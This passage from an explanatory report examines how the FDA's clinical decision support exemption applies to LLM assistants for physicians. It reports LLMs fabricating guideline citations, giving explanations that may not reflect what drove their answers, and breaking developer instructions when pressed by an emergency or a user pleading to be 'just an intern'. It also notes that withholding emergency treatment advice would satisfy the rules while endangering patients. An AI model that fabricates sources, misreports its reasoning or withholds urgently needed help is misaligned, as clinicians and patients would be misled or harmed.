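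*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured what unaided physicians do when the AI is wrong. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and AI suggestions appeared on the screen in about half of them. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it.

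When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms had misled them, so the AI doesn't account for all of the shared mistakes. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and the doctors had no reference materials in either condition. One of the three researchers lists the AI's manufacturer as an affiliation.

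The best evidence from real patients comes from 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an LLM and followed 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the LLM as appropriate more often. However, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result favored the LLM, but the difference could still be due to chance.

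The same trial suggests that clinicians may be poor at telling good advice from bad. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the LLM had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in 284 cases.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier review of 1,469 records from the same clinics, covers the opposite mistake. It identified 115 cases in which the LLM gave potentially harmful advice. The officers adopted the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, although follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. In 118 cases, some of which may overlap with the 115, the LLM helped reduce a risk that was already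 in the officer's notes. The review had no control group. Researchers still need to find out whether the later trial's results apply in richer countries, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### Consequences for the exemption

People who want stricter regulation can argue from these experiments that Criterion 4 is weakest where patients need it most, because a physician who knows the right answer may not need to see the software's reasoning, and one who doesn't may be unable to find the flaw in it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI that assesses patients without a clinician, but it cites the Kenyan records as an example of good average results hiding rare, dangerous errors that clinicians didn't reliably catch. Several of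 its authors are at the company Atman Labs.

Omissions are a particular problem. Wu and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools and found that more than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Criterion 4 concerns the basis for recommendations the software does make. Even a perfect explanation of why a program chose an antibiotic wouldn't show the physician that it should also have recommended a blood test.

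Defenders of a broad exemption can reply that unaided clinicians make mistakes too. Wu and colleagues ask what AI decision support in general should be compared with. They calculate that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, while following an AI system's advice could have done so in 3% to 25%. Doing nothing is a weak comparison, since most patients would at least see a physician. Better evidence for the defenders' position is that physicians in the same study wrote better plans with AI than without it.

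Defenders can also object to making developers offer a list. If a developer adds weak alternatives only to meet Criterion 3, the clinician has more to read and may not think any harder. Spitzer and colleagues' results fit this objection but can't prove it, because they come from one experiment whose groups differed in several ways.

The defenders have the stronger case on single recommendations, because the available evidence gives no good reason to regulate software more strictly just because it names one option. The evidence gives much more reason to care whether that option is right, and the critics' argument is stronger on that point.

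The figures from Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough calculation for a program that works like their ordinary model for most patients and like their biased models for the rest. Without explanations, clinicians would do worse with the program than without it if it worked like the biased models for more than about 20% of patients. With explanations, the limit would be about 33%. The difference between those limits is uncertain. Explanations may let clinicians tolerate a somewhat worse program, but a program that is wrong often enough will still do harm.

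Developers of exempt software don't have to report injuries, so the FDA may never hear about mistakes that clinicians miss. Premarket review would give reviewers a chance to find errors first, though clinicians would still need to watch for them.

The FDA could strengthen Criterion 4 without changing the Act. It already says that some developers may need usability testing, and it could recommend that the tests include deliberate mistakes. Chanda and colleagues propose reporting results separately for cases where the software is wrong and the clinician disagrees with it. A developer could then tell hospitals that physicians caught, for instance, 70% of planted errors with one screen design and 45% with another.

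Such tests could create a legal problem for the developer. Criterion 4 depends on whether the developer intends physicians to review the program's advice independently. A company would find it harder to claim this intent if it knew that most physicians accept the program's mistakes and sold it unchanged. Unless the FDA says how it would treat poor results, a cautious company may prefer not to run the test.

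## How the criteria apply to large language models

Many of the recent experiments on wrong advice used large language models (LLMs). The American Medical Association found that the share of physicians using AI in practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, according to *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*. Those figures include the use of tools for scheduling and writing notes. LLMs are hard to fit into the Act because it exempts software one function at a time, while an LLM will answer almost any question.

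### What the guidance contains about AI

Commissioner Makary presented the January 2026 rewrite as AI policy. "There's an AI revolution," he said in his video, and he promised that the FDA's two new documents would promote "more innovation with AI and medical devices", according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. Some lawyers described the rewrite the same way. Orrick told clients in *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) that the changes eased the path to market for generative AI.

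Covington instead called the guidance "silent on AI", and Gonzalez and Newberger wrote that it doesn't specifically mention AI. They are nearly right, since the FDA refers to AI only once in the January 29 text, when it lists "AI/ML techniques" (ML is machine learning) among the general approaches a developer might describe to clinicians. The words "generative", "language model" and "chatbot" don't appear. A few examples clearly involve machine learning, such as the mammogram program, but the FDA judges them like any other software.

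According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026), Makary also announced that the agency was still developing a "new regulatory framework for AI". This suggests that he didn't regard the decision support guidance as that framework.

The same four criteria apply to an LLM and to a table of drug interactions, but developers have no example of how the FDA would apply them to an LLM. Covington lists clinician-facing chatbots, AI-generated prescription renewals and AI-written referral letters among the products the agency hasn't addressed.

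### One assistant and three requests

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant for physicians. A physician types a question or attaches a file, the software searches a library of guidelines and drug labels, and an LLM writes an answer with links to the passages it used.

The patient in this example comes from Xu's *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article about legal liability for LLM errors. The patient is 82, weighs 58 kilograms and has atrial fibrillation, which can cause strokes. The patient's blood creatinine is 1.7 milligrams per deciliter, a sign of poor kidney function.

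A physician asks an assistant built on a large language model to summarize the guideline on preventing strokes in atrial fibrillation. The assistant meets Criterion 1 because the request involves no image or signal, and Criterion 2 because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act names practice guidelines as medical information. It meets Criterion 3 because the FDA accepts reference information about a disease as support for a clinician. It can meet Criterion 4 if it links to the guideline, states the guideline's version and isn't intended for emergencies.

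A clinical guideline is an accepted source, but an LLM's summary of it might leave out an exception for patients with poor kidney function. The FDA expects general medical information not to omit anything material, so a link beside each statement is more useful than one link to a 120-page document.

Next the physician enters the patient's details and asks which blood thinner is best. Age, weight and creatinine are ordinary medical information, but the general knowledge behind the answer less clearly meets Criterion 2. The guideline and the drug labels are accepted sources, so knowledge the assistant takes from them qualifies. But if the LLM relies on what it learned in training, nobody may be able to trace the advice to an accepted source. The FDA excluded one version of its radiology report tool from enforcement discretion for this reason. A typical answer probably draws on both, and the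 physician can't tell which parts came from which.

An assistant that names one drug fails Criterion 3. The single-recommendation policy probably doesn't apply, because several blood thinners are appropriate for many patients like this one. A ranked list of those drugs would meet Criterion 3.

A small change in the question could change the result. Suppose the physician has already chosen apixaban, a common blood thinner, and asks only for the dose. The label recommends 2.5 milligrams twice a day instead of 5 if the patient meets at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 or more. This patient meets all three, so the label supports only the 2.5-milligram dose. The FDA's examples of exempt software include recommendations on using a drug that are consistent with its current label, if the software also meets Criterion 4.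 The questions of which drug to use and what dose to give can therefore have different legal status, even when the physician asks both in the same software.

Last, the physician uploads a photo of an ECG and asks what it shows. The assistant fails Criterion 1 because it analyzes a waveform. The FDA's list of devices includes a nearly identical product, a program that looks for atrial fibrillation in a waveform from another company's cleared machine. In the agency's view the assistant also fails Criterion 2, and if it answers "atrial fibrillation", it fails Criterion 3 too. The enforcement policy can't cover the assistant, however well it explains its answer. If the physician had read the tracing and typed "ECG shows atrial fibrillation", the assistant could have used that text.

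| Request | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the guideline | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets, with links to the passages | Exempt |
| Name the best blood thinner | Meets | Depends on the source of the answer | Fails with one drug, meets with a list | Depends on the explanation | Device if it names one of several suitable drugs; a list can be exempt |
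| Give the label's dose of apixaban | Meets | Meets | Probably meets | Meets, if it shows the label's conditions | Probably exempt |
| Read the ECG image | Fails | Fails | Fails with a specific diagnosis | Makes no difference | Device |

Requests involving an ECG printout can fall in between, because many ECG machines print their own interpretation at the top of the page. If the assistant only copied that interpretation, it would be using a report, which the FDA appears to accept as medical information. But an LLM that accepts images processes both the tracing and the text, and its developer would find it hard to show that the tracing had no effect on the answer.

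### Intended use when a tool answers anything

A conventional hospital package has separate screens for separate functions, so it is fairly easy to say which functions are devices. A chat box has no such divisions, so the developer has to create them by choosing what to advertise, which files the software accepts and which requests it refuses. The company in this example could block image uploads, or seek premarket review for reading ECGs and keep selling the guideline summaries as exempt software.

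The question is harder for a general-purpose chatbot. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, LLMs intended to influence clinical decisions fall under device regulation, but general-purpose LLMs carry disclaimers against that use. Two companies could thus sell the same underlying model, one as a device and the other as a writing aid. A physician's question about apixaban doesn't by itself make the writing aid a device.

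Even with a disclaimer, a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can be evidence of intent under the FDA's regulations. That knowledge isn't enough on its own if the FDA has already authorized the product as a device, but this protection doesn't clearly extend to a chatbot the agency has never reviewed. LLM companies may also know unusually well how people use their products, because the conversations pass through their servers. If a company also advertised its chatbot's scores on medical exams and offered special accounts to hospitals, its disclaimer would be weak evidence that it didn't intend medical use.

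Martin and Peile argue in *AI in Medicine* that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, as a device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms. OpenAI says it doesn't intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. It can't rely on the decision support exemption, because the product's users are patients. But if the FDA decided that a chatbot popular with physicians had a medical purpose, the company behind it could still argue that the chatbot met the exemption's four criteria.

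### Whether instructions keep a model within the criteria

A developer might try to stay exempt by telling the LLM to give options and never directives. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether this works in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). The design and numbers that follow come from their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

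The researchers used the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a physician's office and that it lacked FDA authorization. It could support a professional's decision but not replace or direct the professional's judgment, and they warned it specifically against directives in urgent cases. Each model then received three requests:

1. a question about preventive care for a hypothetical patient;
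2. a question about an emergency, such as sepsis, a stroke or an opioid overdose; and
3. a plea for help from a user claiming to be "just an intern" who didn't know what to do.

The researchers ran this sequence five times in each of five specialties, which gave 25 responses per model to each request. They counted a response as device-like if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation for the emergency.

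| Request | GPT-4, device-like responses | Llama 3, device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% in the final text |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 36% |

Llama 3 began to give device-like advice in four of its 25 preventive care runs, then quickly replaced the text with a refusal. A physician watching the screen might have read the advice before it disappeared.

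Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but the preprint's table of selected advice lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for both anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither, so either the table or the judgment seems to contain a mistake. This doesn't affect the main result, which concerns whether the models followed their instructions.

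These models are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also based both rules on Criterion 3 and didn't test whether the models gave physicians a basis they could review. But the experiment exposes a problem that better models won't remove. In an emergency, almost any useful answer is specific and urgent, so an LLM can follow the rules only by withholding help. For example, software that refused to mention naloxone, the standard treatment for an opioid overdose, would stay within the criteria, but the patient might die.

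A response that breaks the developer's instructions doesn't by itself make the software a device, because under the Act that depends on what the developer intends. But a company that knew its model failed to follow such an instruction half the time couldn't rely on the instruction as proof of its intent. It would need stronger controls, such as a separate program that detects emergencies before the LLM answers. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA may also need a new kind of authorization for general decision support, since it normally authorizes a device for a specific use. They acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to test the safety of such broad software.

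*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a November audit of the mental health advice that LLMs give clinicians, caregivers and patients, shows how models answer open-ended questions, although it didn't repeat that experiment. The models recommended an average of 11.8 interventions per response, and long lists help a developer meet Criterion 3. The average fell to 5.0 for a bereaved person and 1.6 for someone under ordinary stress, so the models adjusted the length of the list to the case.

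The audit's results are less encouraging for Criterion 4. About 20% of the models' responses mentioned the FDA, nearly always to say that it had approved or cleared something, and few mentioned the organizations that write guidelines. A drug's FDA approval doesn't tell a psychiatrist why it suits a particular patient. A developer could improve on this by connecting the model to a library of guidelines, as the company in the example did.

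### The argument that LLMs can't meet Criterion 4

Xu argues that LLMs don't let clinicians independently review the basis for their advice, even when they appear to.

An LLM writes an answer by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next. If a physician asks why it chose a drug, it writes the explanation in the same way, and the explanation may not describe what led to the choice. Part of Xu's argument is that the physician is then reading another output of the model, not the basis for the first one.

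An LLM may cite a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support its claim, and the physician can't tell without checking. Even checking may not be enough, since physicians who tested a dermatology program often accepted its wrong answers when they thought the cited passages supported them.

Xu also objects that an LLM can present one answer confidently when it was nearly as likely to give another. Xu concedes that such software may still comply with the letter of the guidance, so the objection is more a criticism of the FDA's standard than a reason an LLM would fail it.

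Defenders can reply that Criterion 4 requires a clinical basis that the physician can check, not an account of what happens inside the model. The FDA's wording supports them. Its example of exempt software for kidney failure refers to "the practice guidelines that are the basis of the recommendations", and the basis in its chemotherapy example is a set of clinical studies. Neither example treats the algorithm as the basis. An FDA official also said in 2022 that even deep neural networks could meet the criteria.

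In Xu's hypothetical scenario, an LLM recommends the full 5-milligram dose of apixaban for an 82-year-old patient. Its output wrongly states that she doesn't qualify for the lower dose and cites guideline language that doesn't exist. The busy physician approves the order, and the patient has a severe bleed. Such a failure is plausible. But if the software had shown the label's three conditions for the lower dose next to her age, weight and creatinine, the physician could have spotted the error in seconds without relying on the LLM's explanation.

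The reply is weaker when no outside source settles the question. Suppose the assistant ranks five antidepressants for a patient who sleeps badly and worries about gaining weight. Guidelines may support all five, so the physician has only the LLM's explanation for why one came first. If the real reason was that the drug's name appeared often in the training data, the physician cannot find that out. The FDA's mammogram example shows that the agency cares about such influences.

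An LLM assistant has a good case for meeting Criterion 4 when a label or guideline contains the answer and the software shows the relevant passage, but a weak one when the recommendation depends on a conclusion found only in the model's output. The FDA hasn't endorsed this distinction, but it fits the agency's examples better than the view that every LLM fails the criterion or that any LLM with footnotes meets it.

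Developers can give an LLM the text of a guideline along with the question. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* reports that this makes the LLM's answers easier to verify and reduces invented claims. The article also warns that LLMs remained less accurate and less safe than experts in common cases of high blood pressure.

The disclosures that the FDA recommends are also hard to make, especially for a developer that builds on another company's model. The vendor may not reveal the makeup of the training data or even exactly which version is running, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*. The developer then can't tell clinicians whether the training data represents their patients. It could argue that the relevant data is the library of guidelines, which it can describe fully, but that argument works only for the apixaban dose, not for the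 antidepressants. If the vendor updates the model in June, a validation study from March no longer describes the software the hospital uses. A careful developer would therefore insist on a fixed version in its contract.

### What developers say about their legal status

Sentinel is an LLM agent that reviews readings from patients monitored at home and decides how urgently each one needs attention. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) reports a test of Sentinel on data from the company AnsibleHealth, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The paper states that Sentinel's design "aligns with" the FDA's updated guidance because the agent gives detailed reasoning, cites its data and keeps a human involved.

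Those features matter mainly for Criterion 4, and they don't establish that Sentinel is exempt. Sorting patients by urgency may be a specific output, which would fail Criterion 3, and an urgent case may leave too little time for review. If the home readings are frequent enough to form a pattern, Sentinel also fails Criterion 1. The FDA's closest example, a heart failure program, is a device. A hospital considering such a product should ask for a written statement that it "meets all four criteria", which is a much stronger claim than "aligns with".

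No device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way" as of September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Unless they are breaking the law, companies that sell LLM assistants to physicians must therefore be relying on the exemption, enforcement discretion or a claim that their product has no medical purpose. So far, the FDA has responded most visibly by seeking advice.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

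On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper defines generative AI as AI models that imitate the structure of their input data to produce synthetic content such as text, images and audio, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* doesn't change the law or the guidance. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and isn't meant "to propose or implement policy changes". The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The January guidance therefore still governs LLM assistants.

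The main idea is to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously.

The assistant's guideline summary would probably be at the lowest level of independence, while "give apixaban" would direct an action. If the assistant prepared the prescription for the physician to sign, it might reach the third level. On the other scale, a wrong dose of a blood thinner is far more serious than a wrong hay fever remedy. The four criteria don't account for that difference, but the similar pair of scales in the FDA's 2019 draft did.

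The scales don't determine which LLM functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this gap critically important for many developers. The FDA acknowledges in the discussion paper that "some or all" of the ways people use generative AI in health care may fall outside its focus, but doesn't say which. Covington adds that it's unclear how the scales relate to the three existing device classes.

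For software that is a device, the FDA is considering a "competency" assessment loosely modeled on how physicians train and qualify. Developers would first run the software through standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by having actors play patients, or by running the software in a clinic without showing its output to the staff. Lenz considers these methods reasonable but sees little new in them beyond the terminology. Her more basic criticism is that developers have to decide what counts as a correct output before testing for it, and the paper doesn't explain how to do that for software whose answers vary.

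The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitored it closely afterward. Lenz notes that the device center has made similar offers before but has been reluctant to follow through.

Another proposal for dealing with undisclosed models is to let a company such as OpenAI or Google voluntarily file information about its model with the FDA. Device developers could refer to the file in their applications, with the model company's permission. This would help reviewers, but not necessarily clinicians. A developer seeking the exemption would still have to give physicians enough information to meet Criterion 4.

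### The comments

The FDA had received more than 500 comments offering competing advice by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the respondents.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) is the comment that bears most directly on the exemption. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device, taking the exclusions in section 520(o) into account, before it applies the risk scales. It also asks the agency to confirm that using generative AI doesn't by itself make software a device. Both requests follow from the Act, whose criteria don't mention any particular technology.

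The Chamber also finds the boundary between giving information and directing an action unclear, and asks for worked examples. Developers have had the same trouble with Criterion 3 since 2022. The Chamber agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive doesn't make it less directive, but objects to the word "competency" because passing tests on particular tasks doesn't show that software has a physician's general ability.

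*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers, not physicians, to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their comments concern regulated devices, but the argument raises a problem for the exemption, which assumes that a clinician can judge the software's advice. If physicians can't evaluate an LLM that the FDA has reviewed, it's hard to see why they could evaluate one that it hasn't. The providers could reply that checking one recommendation is easier than checking a whole product, which is true when the physician can look the answer up on a drug label.

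The American Medical Association, or AMA, has also called for oversight based on risk.

### Draft guidance and a proposed law

On October 1, 2026, the FDA published its guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027. They include a draft on generative AI, apparently the only new draft among the top priorities (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency accepted feedback on the list until November 30.

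That schedule is faster than some lawyers expected. In August, Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. But the FDA doesn't have to publish guidance it lists as a priority, and it may abandon what it proposes in a draft, as it did with decision support. The new draft might also cover only how the FDA reviews generative AI devices, leaving developers still unsure which LLM functions are exempt.

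Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed in a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion piece that Congress pass a separate law for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argued that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the proposal.

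The proposal addresses a gap in the current criteria, which treat a teaching hospital that adapts an LLM to its own records the same as a company that sells one to thousands of clinics. If the two models answer the same question, both have to meet the same four criteria. Yet the hospital can watch how its own physicians use the model and correct it quickly, and it may have no staff who know how to prepare an FDA application.

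A separate law would have its own difficulties. A wrong dose harms a patient just as much when the hospital wrote the software, and a hospital may be slow to find fault with a model its own researchers built. Congress would also have to decide how to treat a model that one medical center shares with another. A community hospital that buys its LLM assistant from a company would not benefit from the law, because the four criteria would still apply to that product.
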